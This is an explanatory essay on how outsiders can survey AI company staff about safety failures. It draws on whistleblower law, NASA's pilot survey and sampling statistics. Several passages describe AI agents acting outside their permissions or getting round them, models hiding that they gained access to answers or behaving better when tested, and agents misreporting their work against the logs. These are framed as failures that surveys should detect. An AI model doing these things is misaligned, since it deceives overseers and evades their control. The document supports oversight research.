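Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, according to The Information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI dropped the policy after press coverage. In July 2024, insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements also seemed to require staff to ask permission before reporting to regulators. OpenAI said it had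 never tried to prevent such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October.

OpenAI has since updated the policy, after Anthropic took similar steps. For its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their agreements contained confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they had such clauses, but that these limited only public disclosure and left staff free to report internally or to regulators. OpenAI added that it had non-disparagement terms only in specific cases where the promise was mutual. A third company, apparently Anthropic, said it had no such restrictions.

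The institute also asked whether companies' whistleblowing policies protect staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose "full" protection, while xAI limited it to reports to a competent regulator. But OpenAI explained that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws, which doesn't give staff permission to answer a researcher's survey. The companies' questionnaire answers aren't contracts, so an employee has to check what she signed. She has good reason to read it cautiously, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and one of them links the dismissals to his contact with outside safety organisations.

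### Whom staff may tell

California's SB 53 has protected some AI company staff since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers to retaliate against an employee, or to stop her by contract from speaking, if she meets three conditions:

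- Her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- She has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act itself.
- She tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another such employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

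A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Luskin (2025) calls this standard too high in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, and Sayidali and colleagues compare it unfavourably with federal proposals. But an employee who reports a violation of the act doesn't have to meet that standard. The act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to comply with their own published safety frameworks. An employee who reasonably believes such a company skipped a test it had promised can therefore report this without showing anybody was in danger.

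Luskin's other objections are harder to answer. The act doesn't cover contractors, outside auditors or employees whose work doesn't deal with critical incidents. She also finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one.

An older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, still covers employees outside the definition. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that it protects public and private employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or inside the company. A data-centre engineer could use it to report that her company had broken SB 53, but not to report a danger that broke no law.

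Under SB 53's strongest provision, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without such a rule, an employer's motives are very hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. It gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case.

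Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws outside New York protect only reports of lawbreaking. Illinois seems to be another exception, since Bullock and Arnold quote its statute as covering a good-faith report of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees who think their company has misled investors about safety can also go to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law firm Debevoise explains in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to obstruct such a report, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Debevoise adds that the SEC now gives less priority to enforcing the rule.

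Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects people who report breaches internally or to a competent authority. It also protects some who go public, mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time, when the public is in imminent danger, or when an official report would probably be useless or lead to retaliation. The AI Act covers many safety duties but not everything that might worry an employee. The directive doesn't cover a danger that breaches no EU law.

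No US federal law yet protects AI company staff specifically. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, even if their company has broken no law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same text to the annual defence bill. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley also tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The original bill was still pending in early November.

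The defence bill was stuck too. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to begin Senate debate failed in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing on December 1 over what to put in the final version. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Grassley's supporters may soon have to start again.

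Congress could also weaken existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lau and colleagues say that one of its sponsors is rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. Whether SB 53's employee protections would survive depends on the final wording.

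### Whether a survey answer counts

Independent researchers aren't on SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures. They aren't government agencies, so section 1102.5 doesn't protect their respondents either. The federal bill wouldn't change this, because it also focuses on reports to the government or within the company. An employee could therefore be fired for telling a researcher something she could have told a regulator with legal protection.

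The EU's apparent exception for public disclosure probably isn't much use to a survey. Public disclosure means making information about a breach available to everybody, but survey respondents give their answers to one researcher, who publishes a percentage.

California Labor Code section 232.5 forbids employers to punish staff for disclosing information about their working conditions to anyone, although it doesn't allow staff to reveal trade secrets. A question such as "Would you feel safe raising a safety concern with your manager?" is plausibly about working conditions. Staff may therefore have some legal protection when they answer questions like those in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey, on what stops staff from speaking up, but none when they answer a question about a hidden incident.

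A government body could ask the more dangerous questions itself. If a federal agency ran the survey, a covered employee's answer about a violation of SB 53 would go to a recipient on the list. From January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must report each year, in anonymised and combined form, on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These public reports will somewhat resemble survey results, but they will cover only people who chose to come forward, so they can't show how many others saw something and kept quiet.

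### Three sample answers

The table lists three answers that an employee in California might give a researcher. The last column describes what would happen if she sent the same words to the Attorney General instead, assuming SB 53 covers her job.

| Answer | Breach of confidentiality? | Trade secret? | Protected if sent to the Attorney General? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think there's a 60% chance that some AI company will report a serious incident next year" | Unlikely | No | No, because it reports no danger or violation |
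| "Yes, I know of an undisclosed incident" | Probably | Unlikely | Yes, if she reasonably believes that it shows a violation or a catastrophic danger |
| A description of an unreleased model | Almost certainly | Often | Only if it shows a violation or a catastrophic danger |

The forecast is the safest answer because it gives the employer little to object to, not because any whistleblower law protects it. A near-certain forecast about her own company would be riskier. The employer could also argue that the forecast draws on confidential information, and the strength of that argument depends on the wording of her agreement.

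Answering "yes" confirms a non-public fact, even without details, but it doesn't show that the company broke the law. The company may have reported a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, as SB 53 requires, and the office need not tell the public. Many incidents that would interest outsiders also fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or some other serious harm. Without such harm, the definition still covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that covered up a small rule violation might not count.

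If the company should have reported the incident and didn't, the employee would do better to tell the Attorney General. The Office of Emergency Services also accepts incident reports from the public, but it isn't on SB 53's list of recipients, so an employee who reported there would probably have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection. A surveyor can print the official channels next to the question and advise respondents to take details there. The surveyor could in principle report the incident as a member of the public, but the form asks for its date and a description, which a careful survey avoids collecting.

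An employee who gives a technical description of the model has probably broken her agreement, and the surveyor may now hold a trade secret disclosed in breach of a duty. Paying respondents for detail would make that look worse. Surveyors should say on the form that they don't want technical descriptions, and should probably avoid open text boxes. If a description arrives anyway, they need a lawyer's advice before they use or share it.

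### A cease-and-desist letter

A company may send surveyors a cease-and-desist letter even if they ask for no secrets. Karl Koch told Transformer that an AI company had sent one to his AI Whistleblower Initiative about its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. Transformer reported that the initiative had contacted the company and asked its employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Koch said he was comfortable with the initiative's legal position. He didn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

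The Information also mentions the letter, but the company hasn't given its side publicly, and its legal argument is unknown. A cease-and-desist letter is a demand, not a court order, and this one concerned a campaign rather than a survey. Still, the campaign asked only about reporting channels, so a survey on hidden incidents could provoke a similar letter. Answering one takes a small organisation time and money even if the claim is weak. Employees who hear of it may also conclude that their company would treat taking part in the survey as disloyal.

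### Staying silent when the law allows an answer

Some staff will hold back more than their contracts require. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, discuss this in the context of an outside reviewer who checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They expect staff to withhold or alter information for three kinds of reason:

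- **Psychological:** Staff fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think that speaking up won't change anything.
- **Organisational:** They want to protect their pay, or share an understanding that nobody talks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. They suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward.
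- **Legal:** They worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. Evidence that a company knew of a possible harm and didn't respond could also help to prove negligence in court.

The negligence problem also applies to surveys. If a third of a company's staff said they had known about a danger, someone suing the company could use the published result. Managers would have a reason to discourage participation even if they had nothing against the surveyor.

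Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys or reporting systems, private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, and strong whistleblower protection. They recommend that managers explain what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should share with the reviewer. Companies could also pay bonuses for compliance and penalise non-compliance. These suggestions come mostly from research on auditing and other industries, so nobody knows how well they would work at AI companies.

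An outside surveyor can offer anonymity but can't change anyone's contract or pay. Bonuses for compliance could even make answers less honest if reporting a problem would cost an employee's team money. Explaining what staff may share is probably the most useful remedy, because it would cost a company almost nothing. A surveyor could ask each company for a written statement that it won't punish staff for answering a published list of questions. If a company agreed, respondents could point to its promise. If it refused, the surveyor could report the refusal alongside the results, so readers would know that the company's staff had either answered without permission or stayed silent.

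## Asking staff to report safety failures

Staff who have their employer's permission, or enough protection to answer without it, can tell a surveyor what has already gone wrong as well as what they expect. If enough of them report how many safety failures they have seen, the surveyor can estimate how often such failures happen, including ones that never became public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey is mostly about what stops staff from speaking up, so it won't produce such an estimate. The fullest attempt to get one was in aviation, where NASA paid for nearly 30,000 interviews with pilots.

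### From counts to rates

An incident is an event in which a safeguard failed or something harmful happened. A near miss is an event that would have become an incident if luck or a late safeguard hadn't prevented it. For example, it is an incident if an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) deletes files it had no permission to touch, and a near miss if a monitor blocks the deletion at the last moment. Near misses are usually more common than incidents, so a small survey has a better chance of counting them.

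A count of reported failures means little without an exposure base, the amount of activity in which the failures could have happened. Suppose staff at one company report 20 unauthorised agent actions in 10,000 agent tasks, and staff at another report 10 in 2,000. The second company has fewer reports but a worse record, with five unauthorised actions per thousand tasks compared with two at the first.

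For pilots, the base for a rate is hours flown or flight legs (one take-off to the next landing). Surveys of AI staff need a different base for each kind of failure, such as agent tasks for unauthorised actions and model launches for skipped tests. Even a correct rate can mislead, because a company that monitors its agents closely will notice failures that a careless one misses.

The recall period is the time respondents should cover, such as the last 60 days. Suppose the average employee sees one serious failure every two years. A hundred respondents with perfect memories would report about 8 failures over 60 days and 50 over a year. Chance would typically shift the first count by about 3 and the second by about 7, which is a much smaller share of the total, so the longer period gives a much steadier estimate. But people forget more over a year, and they sometimes misremember a striking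 event from just before the period as falling within it.

### Ten reports of one event

Suppose a company has 400 technical staff, 100 of them answer a survey, and ten say they saw an agent act outside its permissions. All ten may have seen the same event, or each may have seen a different one. Each row of the table describes a case that would produce ten reports on average if a quarter of the witnesses responded.

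| Events at the company | Staff who saw each event | Reports expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 40 | 1 | 10 |

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), an audit of the NASA survey for the US Congress, describes a remedy, which is to divide each report by the number of people who could have made it. If a pilot reports a bird strike on a plane with a crew of three, it counts as one-third of a bird strike. A surveyor of AI staff could ask each respondent how many people saw the event, and then calculate:

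estimated events = sum of (1 / number of witnesses) / share of staff who answered

If all ten respondents say that 40 people saw their event, the estimate is 10 × (1/40) / 0.25 = 1. If they all say 4, the estimate is 10, and if they all say 1, it is 40.

The correction is only as accurate as respondents' guesses about who else was there. It also assumes that witnesses are as likely to answer as everyone else, although people who have seen something alarming may be more eager to. Respondents must count only what they saw themselves, because a single incident that staff read about on the company's chat system could otherwise produce a hundred reports. Asking for the date of each event would expose duplicates more directly, but it would help an employer work out who had reported it.

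### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA began the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) in 1997 to find safety problems before they caused accidents. It planned to interview pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, but interviewed only pilots. Between spring 2001 and December 2004, its contractor interviewed about 25,000 airline pilots and nearly 5,000 general aviation pilots, who mostly fly private or small charter aircraft. These figures come from the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a review by a committee of the US National Academies.

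The contractor drew names at random from a public register of pilots kept by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Each pilot received a letter and then a phone call. The interviewer asked how many hours and flight legs the pilot had flown in the recall period, then how many times each event on a long list had happened, from bird strikes to engine failures.

NASA compared ways of reaching pilots in a trial with 600 interviews. Postal questionnaires cost $67 each and got a 70% response, with 4.8% of questions left blank. Telephone interviews cost $85 each and got 81%, with none left blank, so NASA chose the telephone. When researchers later invited 1,000 pilots to take an internet version, only 128 completed it. Anyone surveying AI staff will probably do it online and should expect a response rate closer to that 13% than to the rates in NASA's trial.

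The National Research Council estimates that 85% of the eligible airline pilots whom interviewers reached in the main survey completed the interview. The response rate was 69% when it included pilots NASA never located. GAO made different assumptions about those pilots and estimated a rate of 64% to 67%.

AIN's *NASA Set To Release Pilot Safety Survey* (2007) puts the project's cost at $11.3 million. Thirty thousand interviews at $85 each would cost about $2.6 million, so most of the money presumably went on designing, testing and managing the survey. The sample was still too small to track the rarest events, since one statistician who had worked with the team said that detecting a change in the rate of complete engine failures would take about 40,000 pilots. No AI company has that many technical staff working on its models, so a staff survey could suggest roughly how common a serious failure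 is but not whether it became 20% rarer last year.

NASA took unusual care in choosing how far back to ask pilots to remember. Its survey specialist asked five pilots to list four weeks of take-offs and landings from memory, then compared the lists with their logbooks. He recommended a recall period of one week, which suits routine flights but would catch almost no serious events. In the trial, the team gave pilots periods from one week to six months. Most of those who commented on their period called it too short, because they wanted to report something that had happened just before it began. After further tests in the main survey, the team settled on 60 days as a compromise. A surveyor could add a separate question so that respondents can also report older events.

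The team also asked 14 pilots to sort cards describing 96 events into groups, and found that pilots organise memories of such events by cause and phase of flight. The specialist recommended asking about the least memorable events first, because strong memories make weaker ones harder to recall.

To protect respondents, NASA didn't ask for the date of an event or which aircraft it involved. Its contractor kept names and answers on separate computer systems and recorded only the week of each interview. These protections made it impossible to tell how many crew members had seen a given event, so the one-third correction was hard to apply.

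Pilots did report failures under these conditions, including their own. *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, a chapter of the same National Research Council review, reports that 161 pilots admitted landing without clearance at an airport with a working control tower. Some answers also changed as outsiders would expect. Pilots reported leaving the cockpit to deal with passengers about 800 times per 100,000 flight hours before the September 11, 2001 attacks, and about 300 times afterwards. This is good evidence that professionals will report failures in confidence, though it doesn't show how many they left out. Pilots were also already used to confidential reporting, and NASA wasn't their employer or their regulator.

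The numbers were the weakest part. The 161 pilots reported 541 landings without clearance, but four of them accounted for 363, and one claimed 303 in 60 days despite flying fewer than 14 legs. Either he gave a wrong answer or someone mistyped it. NASA had decided not to second-guess pilots, so the software mostly didn't ask interviewers to check implausible answers. This problem would be harder in a survey of AI staff, since an agent really can attempt the same forbidden command 303 times in an afternoon. The surveyor has to say in advance whether that counts as one event or 303.

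The sample was also unrepresentative. To find airline pilots in the register, NASA selected those with a flight engineer's certificate, which older pilots were more likely to hold. As a result, wide-body aircraft made up 29% of the survey's sample but 17% of the real total. AI companies don't publish staff registers, so a surveyor would struggle even to measure such a bias.

### How NASA withheld the results

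In 2003, NASA and the FAA agreed to release nothing from NASA's pilot survey until working groups of officials, industry representatives and researchers had agreed on what to publish. According to GAO, the groups never saw the raw data and broke up without reaching agreement. The FAA also doubted that pilots' perceptions could produce reliable rates. NASA stopped interviewing at the end of 2004 without having fully analysed the answers, and in January 2007 handed the survey system to the Air Line Pilots Association, a union. SpaceNews reports that the union replaced the telephone interviews with cheaper internet surveys, but GAO found that it never fully put the internet version into use.

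When an Associated Press reporter requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act, NASA refused, arguing that publication could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. The AP reported the refusal in October 2007, and a U.S. House committee held a hearing that month. Under pressure from Congress and the public, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, promised to release the results.

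NASA published the airline and general aviation answers that December. AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008) described them as heavily redacted and so raw that it was hard to draw useful conclusions. NASA said it did not intend to analyse them.

The National Academies' committee had to work from redacted data too. NASA had grouped the answers by year, so the committee couldn't check, for example, whether a danger rose in winter. It found the implausible counts, the lopsided sample and several badly worded questions, and the National Research Council recommended against using the public data to estimate rates or trends. But *Sample Case* (AeroSafety World, 2009) notes that the committee still considered a sample survey a valid way to collect this kind of information. GAO's assessment was more favorable, calling the project a successful proof of concept.

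Better planning would have fixed many of the survey's flaws, and an early look at the answers would have revealed them. Only NASA could see the answers, and it could keep them hidden by doing nothing. The neglect became public when NASA refused to release the data in 2007.

AI staff who take risks to answer a survey need some assurance that the results will be published. Before collecting answers, the surveyor could publish the tables it intends to fill in, commit to a publication date, and arrange for a second organisation to hold a copy of the data. It should also avoid agreements that let a company delay publication until everyone is satisfied. The second copy could be stolen or sought by a court, so it should leave out any question that could identify a respondent. NASA did have a duty to protect the pilots it surveyed, but GAO points out that other US agencies protect respondents by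 giving vetted researchers controlled access to sensitive data.

### Why voluntary reports can't give rates

NASA already collects reports of safety failures through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report unsafe events by post or online. NASA reviews each report and enters the details into an anonymous database.

The reports show how a mistake happened, which a count of mistakes can't. But nobody knows what share of events people report, and that share changes. In 2006, pilots in Kentucky turned onto a runway that was too short for their plane and had a fatal crash. Reports of pilots using the wrong runway then rose sharply, probably because the crash had made people more willing to report them.

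Suppose 1,000 events happen each year. If people report 2% of them one year and 6% the next, reports rise from 20 to 60 although nothing has become more dangerous. Surveyors avoid this by choosing whom to ask and recording those who saw nothing. Their results can still be skewed if people who answer differ from those who refuse, but they at least know how many refused.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for adverse event reporting for AI, a system that collects reports of harm after a model's release. It would have the same strengths and gap as the ASRS. A regulator that received 60 reports could investigate each one, but would need something like a survey to learn whether there had been 60 events or 6,000.

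### Five questions for AI staff

The questions below put less memorable events first. Under the form's instructions, respondents would count only what they saw themselves, count each agent task once even if the agent misbehaved several times, and leave out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

| Question | Recall period | Exposure base |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many times did you find AI agents running without the monitoring they should have had? | 60 days | Weeks in which you worked with agents |
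| 2. In how many agent tasks did a person or a safeguard stop an agent just before it exceeded its permissions? | 60 days | Agent tasks you ran or reviewed |
| 3. In how many agent tasks did an agent do something its permissions didn't allow? | 60 days | Agent tasks you ran or reviewed |
| 4. How many of the model launches you worked on, internal or public, went ahead before your company had finished the safety tests it had planned? | 12 months | Launches you worked on |
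| 5. How many times did a manager go ahead with a launch that you or a colleague had asked to delay on safety grounds? | 12 months | Requests to delay that you made or witnessed |

Respondents would choose from 0, 1, 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 10, or more than 10, with separate options for "I wouldn't know" and "I'd rather not say". These ranges stop one extreme answer from outweighing the rest, as one did with the landings. Anyone who reports an event would then say roughly how many people saw the most recent one, so that the results can be corrected for double counting.

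The wording is meant to avoid faults that the National Research Council found in NASA's questions. NASA asked how often a plane had been too high or too fast on approach, so an answer of three could mean any mixture of the two. It also asked about "hard landings" without defining them, and even the pilots on the Council's committee couldn't agree on what the phrase meant. "Has an agent behaved dangerously?" would be similarly unclear, so the question refers to permissions, which usually exist in writing.

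Question 5 doesn't imply that the manager was wrong. A company whose managers overruled 6 of 60 requests probably listens to its staff more than one whose managers overruled 3 of 3. If staff made no requests, the surveyor can't tell whether the launches were safe or staff had given up asking.

All five questions ask for facts, so they carry more legal risk than questions asking for forecasts. They would be safest to use with the company's written permission, or in a survey run by a government body to which staff may lawfully report. Respondents should also answer from memory, although the National Research Council thought pilots should have consulted their logbooks. An AI employee who searches her company's incident records just before answering leaves a record of the search.

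### Failures that don't look like failures

A pilot may see signs of engine failure when just a component has failed, and only later analysis of the flight data will show the difference. NASA's survey therefore probably counted more engine failures than the FAA's records, which use a narrower definition. The project team compared the two and inferred that the FAA was missing cases, and the press repeated this. A staff survey that used the term "critical safety incident" from California law without its definition could cause the same confusion.

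AI staff are probably more likely to miss failures than to imagine them. If a model gains access to the correct answers and hides this, as in one of Anthropic's published cases, staff see only a good test result. A model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual also passes. An agent may get round a broken permission to finish a job, and the engineer who wanted the job done may see this as initiative.

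Other failures go uncounted because no rule forbids them. An agent with permission to change anything can do a lot of damage without taking an unauthorised action, so a company with loose permissions could do well on question 3. Similarly, staff can't report that a safety test was skipped if the company never planned one. Engineers who approve hundreds of agent requests a day may also stop noticing the risky ones, especially if none has yet caused harm.

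Asking about visible traces would catch some of these. A respondent can answer "How many times did an agent's account of its work differ from the logs?" without deciding whether the model was deceiving anyone. The surveyor should also record "I wouldn't know" separately from zero. If 60 of 100 respondents answer zero and 40 say they wouldn't know, the rate should be based on the 60. Estimating how many failures those 60 missed would require reading the logs of a random sample of agent tasks, which only the company or an evaluator with access to its systems can do.

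## Few respondents who know one another

Without a staff register like the one NASA had for pilots, an outside surveyor usually sends a link to the AI company employees she knows, asks them to pass it on, and gets a dozen or two answers. With so few answers, she can learn little about how common a view is. Her friends may also think differently from their colleagues, and if they all heard a story from the same person, their answers add little to what that person could have told her. Recruiting more people makes up for small numbers, but it doesn't fix these other problems if the new respondents belong to the same circle or have heard the same story.

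### What sixteen noes can rule out

Suppose the surveyor does manage to pick 16 technical staff at random, as many as Anthropic asked in one of its own surveys. She asks whether the company's next model is too dangerous to release, and all 16 say no. If a share *p* of staff think it is too dangerous, the chance that none of them is among the 16 is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. With one employee in ten alarmed, that chance is still 19%. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the share at which the chance falls to 5%:

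(1 − *p*)¹⁶ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

At a company with 1,500 technical staff, about 255 people could think the model is too dangerous, and a random sample of 16 could miss them all. The calculation also assumes that everyone answers honestly. If half of those people would say no when asked, the limit doubles from 17% to 34%.

| People asked, all answering no | Largest share of staff who could still think yes |
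|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 30 people, dividing 3 by the number asked gives nearly the same figure.

The limit is tighter when the group is small. If 16 members of a 40-person safety team say no, the upper limit on those who think yes is 5 of the 40 (12.5%). If 36 say no, the limit is one. A surveyor who can reach only a few dozen people may learn more by asking nearly all of one team than by inviting people from across the company, though a unanimous result would reveal what each member said.

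All of this concerns how common a view is. But one reliable witness can be enough to establish that something happened, even if fifteen colleagues saw nothing.

### Respondents found through friends

Suppose 20% of staff are seriously worried about safety, and worried staff are four times as likely as other staff to know the surveyor and agree to answer. Worried staff would then make up half of the respondents (0.2 × 4 = 0.8, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for other staff). Surveying more people in the same way wouldn't correct this overestimate, but would make it look more precise. A surveyor who mostly knows unworried staff would underestimate the share who are worried.

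Sociologists who study drug users and other groups with no membership list have a partial remedy called respondent-driven sampling, which Douglas Heckathorn proposed in 1997. Each respondent gets a few coupons to pass on and reports how many members of the group she knows. Someone with 40 contacts is about four times as likely to receive a coupon as someone with 10, so the surveyor gives her answer a quarter of the weight. The weights correct for popularity, but they don't help much if worried staff mostly recruit other worried staff and the chain of coupons is short, as it would be inside a company where people are nervous about forwarding the survey link.

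A surveyor can also compare respondents with the whole staff using public information. The list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, which akrolsmir copied in July 2026, gives employers, so anyone can estimate what share of a company signed. Suppose 10% did, but 8 of the surveyor's 20 respondents (40%) say they did. Six of those 8 are worried about the next model, as are 3 of the 12 who didn't sign, so 45% of respondents are worried. Weighting signatories at 10% instead of 40% lowers the estimate to 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25% = 30%. This corrects only the bias associated with signing. Among people who didn't sign, the surveyor's friends may still be more worried than strangers.

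### Sixteen people with one source

Outsiders often care more about whether staff are right than about what they believe. Suppose 16 employees each estimate how many months it will take their company's models to master some skill, and a typical employee's estimate is off by 8 months. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average is typically off by 8 / √16 = 2 months. If most of the 16 took their figure from one presentation by the head of research, they share any error in that figure, and averaging doesn't remove it.

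The correlation *r* measures this. It is 0 if one person's error is no guide to another's, and 1 if everyone is wrong by the same amount. The uncertainty (variance) of an average of *n* answers is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent answers, because each person's error overlaps with those of the *n* − 1 others. Dividing by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent respondents who would carry as much information:

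effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.3, 16 people are equivalent to 16 / 5.5, or about 3, independent respondents. The average of their estimates is typically off by 4.7 months instead of 2. Even with unlimited respondents, it would be off by 4.4 months.

| People asked | Effective number, *r* = 0.05 | Effective number, *r* = 0.1 | Effective number, *r* = 0.3 |
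|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1 / *r*. With a correlation of 0.3, the dozen METR employees who forecast time horizons would have given about as much information as a thousand. Nobody knows the real correlation among staff at any AI company, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

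Shared sources do no harm if the surveyor picks names at random and only wants to know what share of staff hold a view, because people who got a belief from the same presentation still hold it. Recruiting through a few groups of friends is a problem, because each group tends to think alike and she may have missed the groups that think otherwise. Treating the 16 noes as 3 independent answers to account for this raises the upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes from 17% to 63%. A fuller model of the clustering (a beta-binomial distribution with the same correlation) puts it at 49%.

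The easiest improvement is to invite people from more teams. If answers from the same team have a correlation of 0.3 and answers from different teams have none, 16 people from four teams of four provide about as much information as 16 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 8.4 independent respondents, while 16 people from 16 teams provide as much as 16. The surveyor can also ask how respondents came to their view, with options such as "I saw it myself", "I read an internal document" and "A colleague told me". If 12 of the 16 read the same document and the other four saw it themselves, she has four first-hand accounts and one document, whose quality she should try to check.

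### Seating plans and optimism at Google

The best evidence of such clustering inside a technology company comes from Google's internal prediction markets. Employees used play money, which they could exchange for raffle tickets, to bet on questions such as whether a product would launch on time or how many people would use it. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz matched the trades to records of where each trader sat.

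At Google, people who sat within a few feet of one another made strongly correlated trades. Friendships and shared projects mattered too, but less. Google moved its staff between desks very often, about every 90 days in the US, and those moves showed that the correlation wasn't only due to like-minded people choosing to sit together. Neighbours apparently picked up information or opinions from each other.

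The markets also leaned towards outcomes that were good for Google. New employees were more often on the optimistic side, and the lean was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. For someone surveying an AI company, this is harder to deal with than the seating effect, because picking one person from each team reduces neighbours' influence but can't remove a mood that the whole company shares. A survey sent in the week after a successful launch may collect 200 answers with the same tilt. Sending invitations over several weeks, and recording only the week of each answer, would at least let the surveyor see whether the mood had changed.

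Traders who are clustered and optimistic can still forecast better than experts. A later paper by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), compared markets at Google, Ford and a third company with forecasts by the companies' own experts, and found that the markets' mean squared error was up to 25% lower. The optimistic bias in Google's markets also disappeared as traders gained experience. People who answer a single survey get no such practice, and they don't lose even play money when they are wrong.

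### Private conversations through a go-between

Some surveyors skip the questionnaire and ask people to talk in confidence to someone they trust. The largest published attempt to do this with AI company staff is probably a report for the US State Department. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the department commissioned it in November 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm founded the year before to write reports on AI safety and brief officials.

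Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) say in *Defense in Depth* that they spent thirteen months on the project and spoke with over two hundred people, including officials from the US, the UK and Canada, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at frontier AI developers. TIME reported that they had talked to employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi, 2024) quotes a thread in which the lead author, Edouard Harris, wrote that many technical researchers had come forward on condition of anonymity. Gladstone knew who these researchers were, so they had confidentiality rather than anonymity.

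The table lists the main concerns that Gladstone passed on, with its description of who held them. The last comes from *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a background study that the same three authors submitted in November 2023.

| Concern | Who held it, as published |
|---|---|
| The company is lax about safety because it doesn't want to slow down | One person at an unnamed company |
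| The company couldn't contain an AI that outperforms people at most tasks, although it expects to build one soon | Another person |
| Security wouldn't withstand a sustained attempt to steal models | Many technical staff, at many companies |
| The company tunes its models to pass safety evaluations | An expert with direct knowledge of one company |
| Releasing a particular next-generation model for anyone to download could "break democracy" through its powers of persuasion | One person at a well-known company |
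| Company lawyers stop researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in their papers | Nobody in particular |

A questionnaire with fixed options would miss claims like these. A go-between can also ask follow-up questions, judge whether the speaker is in a position to know, and leave out details that would identify the speaker. The claim about evaluations is useful even if only one person made it, because a regulator with access to the company could check it. The claim about security is weaker than it looks, because "many" could mean a dozen people or a hundred.

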